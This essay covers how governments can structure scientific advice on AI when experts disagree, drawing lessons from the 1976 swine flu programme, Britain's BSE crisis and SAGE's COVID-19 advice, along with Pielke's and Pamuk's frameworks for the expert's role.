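# Designing scientific advice to governments on AI when experts deeply disagree

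## Scientific advice to governments and the problem AI poses for it

Scientific advice is the assessment of evidence, and sometimes of policy options, that experts give to public officials with the authority to decide. Governments seek it on epidemics, nuclear weapons, environmental protection, biotechnology and, increasingly, artificial intelligence. Advisers read published research, judge how far to trust it, and put it into a form that non-specialists can act on. They seldom do new research for the purpose.

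Advising governments on AI is unusually hard because qualified experts' estimates of the chance of grave harm range from negligible to near certain. Governments have to decide whether to make rules while experts still disagree.

### Who advises and who decides

Chief scientific advisers work close to ministers; the European Commission has a group of them. Standing committees consider the same kind of question year after year. The US Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices, for example, recommends who should get which vaccine. Emergency groups, such as the UK's SAGE, meet for the length of a crisis. International assessments review a whole field of research for many governments at once, and the best known are those of the IPCC, the climate panel. Technical institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, employ specialists who can run tests as well as read about them.

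*Making sense of science for policy under conditions of complexity and uncertainty* (2019), a report by a SAPEA working group of European academies, describes scientific advice as only one of many inputs to most policy decisions. Ministers also weigh cost, law and public opinion, and they answer to voters for the result. Roger Pielke writes in *Improve how science advice is provided to governments* that advisers give advice but do not make the decisions. In his view, elected leaders may reject the advice, but the public should know what it was and why leaders did or did not follow it.

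In 1976 President Ford received apparently unanimous scientific advice on swine flu, without the doubts behind it. The flu had broken out that February among army recruits in New Jersey and killed one of them. The immunization committee recommended making a vaccine but did not recommend using it. The director of the Centers for Disease Control wanted to go further, and telephoned the members to ask whether they would oppose immunizing every American within three months. None did, and Ford accepted the plan. By the end of the year 40 million people had been vaccinated, at a cost of $135 million. The pandemic never came, and the vaccine turned out to raise the risk of a rare nerve disease. The political theorist Zeynep Pamuk notes in *COVID-19 and the Paradox of Scientific Advice* (2021) that several members later admitted they had thought a pandemic unlikely.

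### Four roles for an expert

Part of the trouble in such cases is that nobody has settled what role the experts should play. In *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, Pielke describes four ideal-type roles. A reviewer in American Scientist (2008) retells his illustration, in which a visitor asks a local where to eat.

The pure scientist only describes what makes a diet healthy. Pielke doubts that many such people exist. The closest example he gives is a beginning graduate student who has found funding to research whatever the student is curious about.

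A science arbiter answers any factual question policymakers ask but does not tell them what they ought to want. The Swiss site naturalsciences.ch classifies Switzerland's Covid-19 taskforce as a science arbiter.

The issue advocate steers the visitor to one restaurant. In AI, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is advocacy of this kind because it gathers evidence of danger to support a particular treaty.

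The honest broker of policy alternatives lays out the available options and lets the decision-maker choose. Pielke's example is a travel website, which lists possible flights and leaves the choice to the traveller. A government committee acts as an honest broker when it sets out several courses of action, including some that officials had not thought of, with the likely consequences of each.

Pielke accepts open advocacy as necessary in a democracy but objects to "stealth issue advocacy," in which an expert presses for a policy while posing as a pure scientist or an arbiter. Pielke also thinks committees make better arbiters and brokers than individuals do, because one person rarely knows everything relevant or sees past their own biases.

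The American Scientist reviewer finds the scheme too simple, and objects in particular to the idea that offering more options is generally helpful. Britain's Warnock Commission narrowed the options in 1984 by proposing that scientists be allowed to experiment on human embryos only up to 14 days old. That single limit calmed a dispute that a longer list of options might have prolonged. The objection is fair, but the government had asked Warnock for recommendations, and narrowing the choice is much harder to defend when nobody has asked for it.

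### Why useful advice stops being neutral

Pamuk argues that even a careful arbiter cannot stay out of politics altogether. The paradox of scientific advice is that an adviser can become more neutral only by becoming less useful, and vice versa. Neutrality here means refraining from judgements about moral and political values, and usefulness means helping a government set and reach its goals.

The clearest argument for that conclusion concerns when evidence is sufficient. In early 2020 American advisers did not know whether the new coronavirus spread through fine airborne particles, or whether people without symptoms could pass it on. If they understated the value of masks, more people would catch the disease, but overstating it might lead the public to buy up supplies that hospital staff needed. No study could determine which mistake was worse, so anyone who gave a plain answer had to weigh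 the two. Officials told Americans that masks did not work, without mentioning the trade-off, and when they reversed themselves in April, many people did not accept the new advice.

Vocabulary causes a similar difficulty. Words such as "harm", "damage" and "risk" both describe a change and judge it to be bad. An adviser can avoid them, but a minister who hears only that a lake's chemistry has changed does not know whether to worry.

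A committee that wants to make only well-supported claims will leave out outcomes for which the evidence is thin, yet these can dominate a decision. Suppose one outcome has a 1% probability and would cause a loss of 1,000 units, while another has a 50% probability and would cause a loss of 10. Multiplying probability by loss gives an expected loss of 10 for the first and 5 for the second. A summary that mentions only the more likely outcome therefore omits two-thirds of the total expected loss.

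Pamuk considers two ways out of the dilemma, from the philosophers Gregor Betz and Heather Douglas. Betz would have advisers hedge each claim until it is beyond reasonable doubt. For AI, this produces statements such as "catastrophic harm cannot be excluded", which are true but nearly useless to someone drafting a law. Douglas would have advisers weigh the consequences of error themselves. That works for air pollution, because society long ago reached a rough agreement on how to balance lives against industry, but no such agreement exists for a new technology. Pamuk concludes that no committee can escape the dilemma alone, and that committees should open their assumptions and internal disagreements to public debate.

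This argument is philosophical, illustrated by cases, and Pamuk concedes that evidence on how published dissent affects politicians is scarce. The SAPEA group warns more generally that empirical studies cannot show conclusively which model of advice works best, since people disagree about what would count as success. The paradox is still visible in current AI advice. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) survey the risks of general-purpose AI and the methods for managing them, but make no policy recommendations. This helps governments with opposed policies accept a single text, though it leaves each of them to work out alone how to act on it.

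### What experts disagree about

When advisers disagree, a government's first instinct is often to fund more research. Whether that helps depends on what the advisers disagree about.

Some disagreements are about facts and measurements. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, agreed with the AI developer Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low. But it disagreed about whether those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold, which METR thought plausible. Better measurement and a clearer threshold could settle a question like that, much as later studies settled most of the argument about masks.

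Disagreements about models, meaning accounts of how the world works, are harder to resolve. Bengio and colleagues report that some economists expect new jobs to offset those lost to AI, while others expect large falls in employment and wages. Both views are consistent with the early data, which show no effect on overall employment but some signs of weaker demand for junior workers in exposed occupations. Research helps if the rival models' predictions differ soon enough to test, but often they don't. Jan Kwakkel points out in *Managing deep uncertainty* that complex systems have built-in limits to predictability and keep changing, so nobody ever understands them completely.

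Experts who define terms differently can seem to disagree about facts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* defines a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of the world's population, or roughly 800 million people. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which draws on 272 experts, sets the threshold at more than a million deaths or a loss above $100 billion. Those experts put the probability of catastrophe within five years at 10% or higher for 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk, assuming business as usual. A minister who compared that figure with an estimate for 800 million deaths would see a sharp disagreement where there may be none. Agreeing on definitions before anyone gives an estimate would prevent this confusion.

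The last source is values. When COVID-19 vaccines were scarce, the US immunization committee first proposed vaccinating all essential workers before older people. Its members accepted a somewhat higher death toll, which they called minimal, because essential workers included more people from the minorities hit hardest by the disease. Critics replied that the increase would be thousands of deaths, many of them among elderly people from those same minorities. The committee then moved people over 75 up the list. Estimates of the additional deaths sharpened the dispute, but data could not settle how many deaths a fairer distribution is worth.

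Pielke makes the same distinction with a thought experiment. Fifty people in an auditorium who hear that a tornado is coming all want the same thing, so information about its path will settle what they do. No amount of information will settle whether those fifty people think their community should permit abortion. The American Scientist reviewer replies that a dispute can move from one kind to the other, as burning carbon ceased to be purely a matter of taste when knowledge of climate change grew. The reviewer is right, so officials should reconsider which kind a dispute is as evidence comes in, but research still can't be relied on to resolve a conflict over values that exists when they have to decide.

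### Deep uncertainty and the evidence dilemma

Ordinary risk analysis needs a model that links actions to outcomes, a probability for each outcome, and a value for each outcome. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* defines deep uncertainty as the condition in which experts or stakeholders do not know, or cannot agree on, one or more of these.

Differences in probability estimates alone can determine whether a policy seems worthwhile. For example, two advisers might agree that a safety rule costing $1 billion would cut the risk of an AI catastrophe by a tenth. If one puts that risk at 10%, the rule removes one percentage point and pays for itself if the catastrophe would cost more than $100 billion. If the other puts the risk at 0.1%, the rule removes a hundredth of a percentage point, and the catastrophe would have to cost more than $10 trillion. In reality, the advisers would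 probably also dispute whether the rule works (a question of models) and how to price the loss of human lives (a question of values).

A second difficulty is deciding when to act, which Bengio and colleagues call the evidence dilemma. A government that acts on weak evidence may entrench useless or harmful rules, while one that waits for strong evidence may leave people exposed to harm. The swine flu programme shows the risk of acting early, and Britain's slow response to COVID-19 in March 2020 is the usual example of the risk of waiting. The dilemma is sharper in AI because the best systems improve from month to month, while major laws take years. Even assessments of the evidence age quickly. The International AI Safety Report, released in February 2026, drew on evidence published before December 2025.

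A government risks little by waiting for more evidence when harm would build slowly and could be undone. It can also act to get that evidence sooner, and several jurisdictions have begun to do this by requiring developers to disclose safety information and report incidents.

### What AI adds

Advisers on vaccines and climate have met all of these difficulties. Four things make AI a harder case.

Experts disagree widely, and much of their disagreement looks deep, meaning that it persists after qualified people have shared their evidence and arguments. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) recounts that researchers in one of the field's largest surveys gave answers from 0% to 100% when asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control over the future. Two extreme respondents are enough to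 produce that range, so an earlier exercise, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, is more telling. In it, a worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and a sceptical group at 0.12%, a gap of more than a hundredfold.

Experts on AI risk work amid organised advocacy. The 2025 treaty proposal claims a "broad consensus" that misaligned AI poses a significant catastrophic threat, and supports this with a public statement, remarks by company heads and a survey. In that survey, 38% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform humans at every task, so most saw a smaller chance or none. People can think a risk below 10% well worth addressing, but a minister who met only the word "consensus" would not learn how the answers were distributed. Governments also cannot easily find eminent advisers who have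 stayed out of the argument. The proposal quotes Yoshua Bengio's 2023 estimate of a 20% chance of catastrophe, and Bengio now chairs the International AI Safety Report and co-chairs the UN AI Panel (UN, 2026).

The firms under assessment hold much of the best evidence. Developers know what data they used, what went wrong in training and how their unreleased models perform, and they have commercial reasons to keep this information private. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on unusually deep access to a company's internal data about how far AI is speeding up its research. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, arguing that it could help other developers move faster. As a result, outside readers cannot fully check the basis for METR's conclusions.

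Finally, forecasts about AI are hard to score. A weather forecaster who gives a chance of rain every day builds up a record within months, but the panel in Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* is predicting AI's effect on human society by 2040, and no one can score those answers for another 14 years. Forecasts of rare events are even harder to score. If the deadline passes without a catastrophe, the two advisers who put the risk at 10% and 0.1% will have given that outcome a 90% and a 99.9% chance. The outcome therefore favours the sceptic by a ratio of only 1.11 to 1, which is weak evidence about which adviser a minister should believe next time.

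## Keeping advice apart from the decision: the BSE crisis

Bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, is a fatal brain disease of cattle that spread through British herds in the 1980s. For seven years, British governments cited scientific advisers in assuring the public that it posed only a remote risk to people. On 20 March 1996, the government announced that people had probably caught it. The advisers' first judgement was defensible given what anyone knew at the time. It caused harm later because officials passed it on without its conditions and ministers let advisory committees take decisions that belonged to elected politicians.

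### From the first cases to the announcement

Government vets identified BSE in November 1986. Within about a year, epidemiologists had traced it to meat and bone meal, a cheap protein feed that renderers made from the remains of cattle and sheep. The Ministry of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food (MAFF) led the response and was responsible for both the farming industry and food safety. Nick Brown, a later agriculture minister, told Parliament that ministers knew by 24 February 1988 of some civil servants' suspicions of a link with human health, but did not tell the public (Hansard, 2001).

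That spring the government asked Sir Richard Southwood, an Oxford zoologist, to lead a small working party on what the disease meant for animals and people. Before the group recommended anything, MAFF banned the feeding of ruminant remains to cattle and sheep from 18 July 1988. Southwood recalled in *Too secret...too late* that the ban was to last only six months, and that the working party had to press MAFF to make it indefinite.

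The working party delivered its final report in February 1989. It advised manufacturers to keep cattle offal out of baby food but did not ask for a wider ban. MAFF went further and barred brain, spinal cord and several other organs from all human food from November 1989. In 1990 the government set up the Spongiform Encephalopathy Advisory Committee (SEAC), a standing group of outside scientists that advised it for the rest of the crisis.

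In May 1990 vets found a disease similar to BSE in a domestic cat. The same month John Gummer, then agriculture minister, offered his four-year-old daughter a beefburger in front of television cameras. In 1995 inspectors found that some slaughterhouses were leaving spinal cord on carcasses, in breach of the offal ban. By March 1996 the national surveillance unit had identified ten unusually young patients with a new form of Creutzfeldt–Jakob disease, a fatal human brain disease. SEAC concluded that the most likely cause was exposure to BSE before the 1989 ban, and the health secretary, Stephen Dorrell, reported this to the Commons on 20 March. By February 2001 the new form, variant CJD, had killed 86 people in Britain, and the total eventually passed 170.

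### How "remote" lost its conditions

Southwood's working party thought it most unlikely that BSE would affect human health, but its report added that if this was wrong the implications would be "extremely serious". The two judgements belonged together because the second gives a reason for precautions, and somebody who hears only the first may wonder why they exist.

Calling the risk "remote" also depended on assumptions, mainly that BSE would behave like scrapie, a related disease that had infected British sheep for over 200 years with no evidence of spread to people. Nobody had established this in 1989. The lack of human patients was weak evidence for it, because diseases of this family take years to cause symptoms. A study of a cluster of victims at Queniborough, a village in Leicestershire, later suggested an incubation period of 12 to 15 years, according to the Foundation for Science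 and Technology's *The BSE Inquiry* (2001), a record of a discussion held after the crisis. On that estimate, somebody infected in 1984 would have fallen ill between 1996 and 1999, so scientists in 1989 should have expected to see no patients whether or not BSE could infect people.

The risk also depended on how the infection reached people. Farmers Weekly's *Government adviser saw BSE risk to humans in 1989* (1998) reported that Southwood, in a private letter of 5 July 1989, expressed anxiety about a "moderately high" risk from injections of serum taken from British cattle. Makers of vaccines and other medicines used cattle serum until 1991. Anyone who knew only the headline finding would not have guessed that the chairman thought injections were riskier than eating beef.

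The first ministerial announcement of the report included its warning, but in later years ministers repeated only the reassuring half, as critics often say. In March, the agriculture minister told the Commons that the implications would be "serious" if the working party proved wrong, omitting only the report's word "extremely" (Hansard, 1989). The House of Lords Hansard records almost the same words. A few weeks earlier, on the day MAFF told MPs that it had just received the report, a written answer stated that there was "no evidence" that the disease could pass to humans (Hansard, 1989). This was true, but the incubation period was so long that the lack of evidence gave MPs almost no information.

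Over the following years, official statements stopped including the warning. Ministers and officials cited Southwood as though the working party had proved the risk remote, when it had given a provisional opinion based on little evidence. The cat's illness should have prompted a public review, because scrapie was not known to infect cats and much of the argument relied on the comparison with scrapie. Instead, the Chief Medical Officer told the public that everyone could eat British beef safely.

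According to The Lancet's *The Phillips report on BSE and vCJD*, ministers and officials at MAFF decided on 7 December 1995 to use SEAC to persuade people that beef was safe. SEAC's chairman, John Pattison, accepted an invitation to write to a newspaper, and his letter became the basis of a press conference a week later. Pattison wrote that, given the measures SEAC had recommended, the committee had "a high degree of confidence" in the beef reaching the shops. That judgement was also conditional, because the measures worked only if slaughterhouses carried them out. The announcement of human infection came about 14 weeks after the press conference.

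### What the Phillips Inquiry found

A public inquiry under Lord Phillips, a senior judge, published its report in October 2000. It found that ministers had believed the risk was remote and, fearing that the public would overreact, had mounted a campaign of reassurance that turned out to be a mistake. It did not accuse them of lying. Presenting the findings to Parliament, Brown quoted Phillips's word for the campaign's aim, "sedation". Brown's party had since replaced the government at fault, but he was careful to tie each criticism to the inquiry's text.

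Secrecy weakened the precautions as well as public trust. In the first months, MAFF restricted what its vets could tell others about the disease. Later, it failed to explain the possible danger to the people who had to enforce the offal ban. Slaughterhouse workers who had heard for years that beef was safe had little reason to think that a strip of spinal cord left on a carcass mattered. The feed ban did not fully work either. Southwood believed that if MAFF had enforced it rigorously, the disease would have vanished from British cattle before the first human case.

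Officials sometimes did not give their advisers relevant facts. Brown told MPs that scientists had on occasion advised without information the government held about enforcement. In an example from the Foundation for Science and Technology discussion, Southwood's working party recommended that cattle should not eat meat and bone meal, but did not realise how much of it farms already had in stock.

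Scientists who challenged the official line were often ridiculed. The best known, the microbiologist Richard Lacey, was right that people could catch BSE from food, though far fewer died than he had feared. Officials could not have known in 1990 which parts of such a warning would prove correct. The Royal Society, Britain's academy of science, responded to the government's plans after the inquiry in *Scientific Advice and Policy Making*. It accepted that a maverick view may prove "totally misconceived" but still recommended debating it openly. If the conflict continues after a fair hearing, critics have less reason to claim that the establishment stifled them. If real uncertainty remains, the committee should say so and, where possible, identify research that would reduce it, with the likely time and cost.

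The Phillips inquiry was milder than many critics on whether MAFF favoured farmers. The ministry had two duties that could conflict, but the inquiry concluded that it had not made a policy of putting producers ahead of consumers. Southwood, who had dealt with its officials, thought them too optimistic and too inclined to take a "soft" line with industry. Both may be right, because officials who worry first about beef sales can favour farmers without a policy of doing so.

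The most important finding for the design of an advisory system is that, in The Lancet's summary, MAFF and the Department of Health "virtually delegated policy-making to SEAC". Kerr (1998), in *Letter from Gaynor Kerr to Dr R G Will*, recorded that successive governments had accepted and acted on all of SEAC's advice. This could mean that the advice was excellent, or that nobody in government was weighing it against cost, ease of enforcement and public trust, which SEAC's scientists had no mandate to do. If SEAC got the balance wrong, voters could not remove its members, and ministers could say they had only followed the science.

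### Politics inside the advice

Phillips largely treated the scientific advice as a sincere judgement that officials then misused. Patrick van Zwanenberg and Erik Millstone, researchers in science policy, argue in *BSE: Risk, Science, and Governance* (2005) that politics had already shaped the advice. MAFF chose the members of the working party, none of whom specialised in this family of diseases, and supplied the secretariat and much of the information. Van Zwanenberg and Millstone say that advisers also held back from recommending some precautions because they expected the ministry to find them unacceptable. MAFF could then present the measures it had been willing to tolerate as the ones that science required.

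Some of the evidence for this comes from Southwood. He told the inquiry that, in a conversation before the group started work, Sir Derek Andrews, MAFF's most senior official, had expressed the hope that its recommendations "would not lead to any increase in public expenditure". According to Farmers Weekly's *BSE Inquiry* (1998), Andrews challenged this and said no record would bear that interpretation. The dispute matters less because Southwood also admitted that he feared public criticism for wasting taxpayers' money. An adviser with that fear may trim a recommendation without any instruction from an official.

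Although political framing narrowed what the advisers thought they could ask for, the working party did not simply write what MAFF wanted. It pressed for the indefinite feed ban, and its early call to destroy visibly sick cattle committed the government to paying compensation.

The two accounts suggest different reforms. If Phillips is right, a government should pass advice on faithfully, publish it, and enforce the measures it adopts. If van Zwanenberg and Millstone are right, the way the government framed its question could still distort the advice, so it would also have to publish the question, its reasons for choosing the members, and any limits it had set. These additional steps take little extra work, so governments can adopt them without first settling the historical argument.

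A ministry might ask a committee how to reduce a risk from AI "without slowing investment". A minister is entitled to set such a limit, but should publish it in the committee's terms of reference so that readers can see that the scientists did not choose it.

### Writing down who decides what

The practical remedy is a short record that officials and advisers agree on before the work starts, complete together, and attach to the advice. It should state who decides, what the advisers may recommend, which assumptions underlie the advice, and what new evidence would be grounds for revisiting it. The Royal Society asked for much of this in 2001. It wanted committees to have clear terms of reference and to stay out of policy unless those terms, and the members' expertise, covered it. It also wanted an audit trail of how decisions were reached, so that officials could easily check whether new findings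 justified a review.

The table compares the BSE crisis with a hypothetical case in which a government has to decide whether AI agents may run parts of the electricity grid.

| What to write down | What happened with BSE | Invented AI case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who decides | Two ministries in effect left policy to SEAC | The energy minister |
| What advisers may recommend | Southwood's informal working party found itself making policy | They compare three options but do not choose one |
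| Assumptions | BSE behaves like scrapie; slaughterhouses remove the offal | Agents cannot reach grid controls; the best agent passes under 20% of a set of attack tests |
| What reopens the advice | No agreed trigger; the cat did not change the message | An agent passes 20% of the tests, or an operator gives one access |

Suppose the advisers say in January that the chance of an AI agent causing a major blackout within a year is 1%. In May a new agent passes 35% of the attack tests. Under the agreed record, that result makes the estimate lapse, even though it may still be right. Ministers must stop quoting it, and the committee has 14 days to confirm or replace it. In the meantime, the minister can impose a temporary restriction and answer for that choice in parliament. The record should also name the official who runs the tests, because the trigger works only if someone is watching for it.

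Southwood's report might have included a similar line, such as "Reopen this advice if BSE infects a species that scrapie does not." The cat's infection would then have required a review in May 1990, nearly six years before the announcement. If SEAC was right that the first patients caught the disease before the 1989 offal ban, that review would have come too late for them. But it could still have given MAFF a strong reason to enforce the ban, and stopped ministers from citing the old judgement as if nothing had changed.

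Separating advice from decisions also creates problems. The Royal Society warned that officials may not grasp the full implications of scientific advice, while scientists may not know enough about the system they are advising on, such as the stocks of feed on farms. A government should therefore keep the power to decide separate from the advice, but let officials and scientists talk to each other. Senior officials can sit in on a committee and supply practical facts, provided they keep scientific advice distinct from policy. A participant in the Foundation for Science and Technology discussion also asked for committee members "with mud on their boots", which for AI would mean people who have operated the systems in question.

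Independence also depends on the staff. The Royal Society wanted the secretariat to report to the committee's chair and to come from outside the part of the department that makes the policy. It thought the chair should be an independent scientist with the skill to run a committee, even if that person lacked detailed knowledge of the subject. It also wanted committees to raise related issues and new findings without being asked, which guards against a department asking too narrow a question.

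Advice on the most urgent questions about BSE was delayed while the government assembled Southwood's group. The Royal Society proposed that the chief scientific adviser arrange interim advice in such cases, and noted that some emergencies need a group within days. But a committee working to an artificially tight deadline may skip over opposing views. A government can avoid some of these problems by keeping a standing AI committee and agreeing in advance which questions justify an emergency meeting.

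### The reforms and their limits

Some reforms came before Phillips reported. The Food Standards Agency, which opened in 2000, took over food safety from MAFF, with consumer protection as its main objective. Its board met in public, and it published its advice to ministers. New government guidelines told departments to identify early the issues that would need scientific advice, to consult widely where the science was uncertain, and to publish the advice they received. A code of practice for advisory committees followed, and three departments now provided SEAC's secretariat. Brown promised to publish the scientific advice behind MAFF's decisions but keep policy advice private. That distinction was tested again over SAGE's papers during COVID-19.

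Behaviour changed more slowly than the rules. The Lancet complained that when the new agency lifted part of the ban on calves' offal in October 2000, neither the agency nor the agriculture minister drew public attention to the change. When foot-and-mouth disease struck British livestock in 2001, the Royal Society doubted that the government had fully followed its own guidance, for instance in its use of epidemiology. Just Food reported that Malcolm Ferguson-Smith, a member of the Phillips Inquiry, feared the inquiry's 16-volume report would become a "£26m doorstop". He said that the task force handling the outbreak had overlooked the inquiry's recommendations.

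The European Union wrote the separation into law in 2002, in the regulation that created the European Food Safety Authority. The authority's scientists assess risk, estimating how likely and how severe a harm is. The European Commission, the member states and the European Parliament manage risk, choosing what to do about the harm, and may also weigh matters such as cost and feasibility. If the authority and a national agency disagree on a substantial scientific point, they must either resolve it or publish a joint document explaining what is in dispute. AI bodies could copy that duty with little change, and ministers would then not have to work out alone why two expert assessments conflict.

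### Why assessment is never free of values

The Royal Society supported the separation but did not claim that advice on scientific evidence would ever be "entirely value free". Like the American advisers on masks, Southwood's working party had to weigh one possible mistake against another. Demanding firm proof of a risk to people favoured the beef industry, and because the incubation period was so long, that proof could not come in time to prevent infections. A lower standard would have protected consumers at the industry's expense.

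The same problem arose in 1999, after the EU had agreed to lift its ban on British beef exports. France's food safety agency advised that some risk remained, while the EU's scientific committee found the safeguards sufficient, and France kept its ban. Both bodies consisted of qualified scientists, and neither formally decided policy. They disagreed partly about how much remaining doubt was tolerable, the kind of judgement that separating advice from decisions was supposed to leave to politicians.

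Van Zwanenberg and Millstone propose adding an openly political step before the assessment, in which policymakers say which harms count, which evidence is admissible, and how the scientists should treat gaps in it. The Codex Alimentarius Commission, which sets international food standards, calls this "risk assessment policy" and expects officials to settle it beforehand in consultation with the assessors and other interested parties. In the electricity example, the minister would decide before the assessment began whether near misses count as harm and whether missing test results are a reason for caution.

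Ministers cannot foresee every such choice, so assessors will still have to make some of them. Pamuk's argument that useful advice cannot be wholly neutral therefore still holds, even with the extra step. But separation can still serve the Royal Society's more modest aim, which was that policymakers should be able to tell an interpretation of evidence from a comment on policy, and recognise the cases in between. Advisers can help by marking where a different view of acceptable risk would have changed their conclusion.

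One view in the Foundation for Science and Technology discussion was that politics should stay out of critical decisions on human health altogether. A participant who had advised ministers disagreed, having found that they asked basic, common-sense questions and challenged their officials' views. A minister who had asked in 1989 how long BSE would take to appear in people would have learned why the absence of human cases was little reassurance.

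## Asking the questions and choosing the experts: COVID-19

When COVID-19 reached Britain in early 2020, officials and scientists accepted that advisers should leave decisions to ministers. Much of the trouble with the advice arose at two earlier steps, when officials chose the experts and told them what the government needed to know. Mistakes at those steps help explain why a group that included some of the world's leading epidemiologists did not recommend strict measures until mid-March.

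### How SAGE worked

SAGE, the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies, has no permanent members. The Government Chief Scientific Adviser convenes it and, in a health emergency, co-chairs it with the Chief Medical Officer for England. In 2020 these were Sir Patrick Vallance and Sir Chris Whitty. Hallett (2025) reports in *Core decision-making and political governance*, a report of the public inquiry into the pandemic, that SAGE first met about COVID-19 on 22 January 2020. By February 2022 it had met 105 times, and more than 350 scientists had contributed. Nobody had planned for so many meetings or contributors. In *The 2009 Influenza Pandemic*, an official review of the response to swine flu, Hine (2010) counted 22 meetings in that emergency, the first for which the government used SAGE.

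Vallance and Whitty drew up the first list of experts with SAGE's secretariat, which came from the Government Office for Science, and changed the list as the questions changed. Participants debated the science, while observers from government departments listened, occasionally asked a question, and reported back to their colleagues.

SAGE's sub-groups did most of the detailed work. One, SPI-M-O, compared models of the epidemic from several universities, and another, SPI-B, advised on how people were likely to behave. SAGE later added groups on subjects such as social care and ethnicity. Officials sent the sub-groups requests, known as commissions. At first these came mainly from the Cabinet Office unit that served COBR, the committee in which ministers manage emergencies, and from May 2020 from a new Covid-19 Taskforce. Sub-groups could also start their own work.

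*Second Witness Statement of Sir Patrick Vallance* (Vallance, 2023) describes how SAGE's discussions became advice. At the end of each discussion, Vallance, then one of SAGE's two chairs, summed it up and asked the participants to accept, challenge or change the summary. The secretariat recorded the result in the minutes, both chairs approved them, and the minutes went round government as SAGE's formal advice. Vallance and Whitty then presented the advice to COBR and briefed the prime minister, while the other scientists had almost no contact with decision-makers.

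The last step became confused at a critical time. On 16 March 2020, the day SAGE called for much stricter social distancing, the government set up four new ministerial groups. For about two months, Vallance found it unclear how scientific advice was reaching them. Two Cabinet committees replaced the groups at the end of May. Vallance thinks any future system needs a single, consistent "docking point" for advice.

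### Choosing people in a hurry

SAGE's chairs had to find advisers within days, and Vallance acknowledged a tendency to appoint people who were already "known". Lucy Yardley, a psychologist who co-chaired SPI-B, told the inquiry that nobody had time for a systematic search. Only people who could take time away from their jobs and duties at home could contribute much, and most of them worked unpaid.

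A well-known expert is often a good one, so this method did produce strong scientists. Its weakness was how much they had in common. Leon Danon, a modeller on SPI-M-O, said that colleagues from two London institutions, Imperial College and the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, dominated the group, and that a broader one would have given more robust advice. In the House of Commons Health and Social Care and Science and Technology Committees' *Coronavirus* (2021), a joint report on the pandemic, MPs counted 87 people who had taken part in SAGE and found that all but one came from UK institutions. (They left out Demis Hassabis, the head of the AI company DeepMind, who attended in a personal capacity.)

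British scientists collaborate widely abroad, so the count alone proves little. Richard Horton, editor of The Lancet, gave more telling evidence. His journal had published alarming papers on the Chinese outbreak on 24, 29 and 31 January, but he could not find them among the evidence that SAGE later released. He said he would have asked the scientists on the front line to tell SAGE what was coming. The MPs also concluded that, until a social care group began work in May 2020, SAGE either had too few people who knew the sector or gave too little weight to its problems. By then hospitals had discharged many untested patients into care homes.

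The secretariat invited the chief scientific adviser for Wales to SAGE, but the post did not cover health and the adviser did not attend. Nobody from the Welsh government sat in until 11 February, when the adviser who did cover health joined as an observer.

Whitty warned that if SAGE had invited every group with a claim to be there, it would have become "impossibly large" and had less time to challenge the science. Hallett accepted this but still wanted a better mix of disciplines and backgrounds. She recommended a register of willing experts, refreshed through open calls for applications. This is a strong proposal because the slow part of the search happens before the emergency. A register for AI would need people who run hospitals, banks and power grids as well as people who build models.

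### Questions too narrow, too vague or never asked

Many of the questions the experts received were hard to use. Vallance recalled requests too detailed for the evidence available, and SPI-M-O sometimes could not keep up with demands to model very specific policies, because the options multiply quickly. Five measures that can each be on or off make 32 combinations, and three possible starting dates for each combination make 96. If ministers change their minds a few days later, much of that work is useless.

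Other requests were too vague. Leaders of the behavioural group and of NERVTAG, a committee on new respiratory viruses, told the inquiry that they sometimes had to work out what officials meant before they could begin. Departments also went straight to sub-groups instead of using the central route, often with very short deadlines. Whitty thought that a central clearing house, where senior scientists and policymakers sorted the requests together, would have helped from the start. Officials set up something like it in summer 2020, when they began to triage and track requests. From December 2020 the head of the Taskforce attended SAGE and SPI-M-O meetings, which gave modellers a better idea of which policies were conceivable.

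The most damaging failure was that nobody clearly asked the advisers about lockdown. In early March the government had not told them what it was ultimately trying to achieve, or which measures it would refuse to consider. John Edmunds, a modeller on SPI-M-O, told the inquiry that the group was "slow to model" lockdown in detail because it was not clear that such radical measures were "politically acceptable". Michie, Ball, Wilsdon and colleagues (2022) went further in *Lessons from the UK's handling of Covid-19*, writing that the modellers left lockdown out because they did not think it was an option, although China and Italy had already imposed one.

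The reasoning was circular, because advisers left an option largely unexamined when they doubted ministers would accept it, and ministers then had little analysis that might have persuaded them to. Dominic Cummings, then the prime minister's chief adviser, told MPs that when No. 10 staff concluded on 14 March that the country had to lock down, there was no plan for a lockdown and SAGE had not modelled one. Two days later, SAGE agreed to base its advice on modelling and the health service's needs, and to stop relying on the limited evidence about whether the public would comply. The lockdown began on 23 March, and most people obeyed it.

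By mid-March the advisers believed that cases were doubling every three days, or growing about fivefold in a week. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025) gives a modelled estimate that a lockdown one week earlier would have reduced deaths in England in the first wave by about 23,000. The commissioning process was to blame for only part of that week's delay, since ministers took several days to act even after SAGE changed its advice. But earlier work on lockdown would have given them a plan to act on.

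Sorting requests better did not fully solve the problem. When the government prepared to lift England's remaining restrictions in July 2021, SPI-M-O modelled what might happen under various assumptions about people's behaviour. According to Michie and colleagues, it did not model keeping the restrictions in place, apparently because nobody had asked it to, so ministers lacked the obvious comparison.

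Ministers should therefore state their aims and limits when they commission advice, as Hallett recommended. They should also allow advisers to examine options beyond those limits, or a clear statement of what ministers dislike will only make the modellers more cautious. Scotland's COVID-19 advisory group had that freedom. Its chair estimated that the Scottish government had commissioned about 80% of the group's advice, and on eight occasions the group offered advice that nobody had requested.

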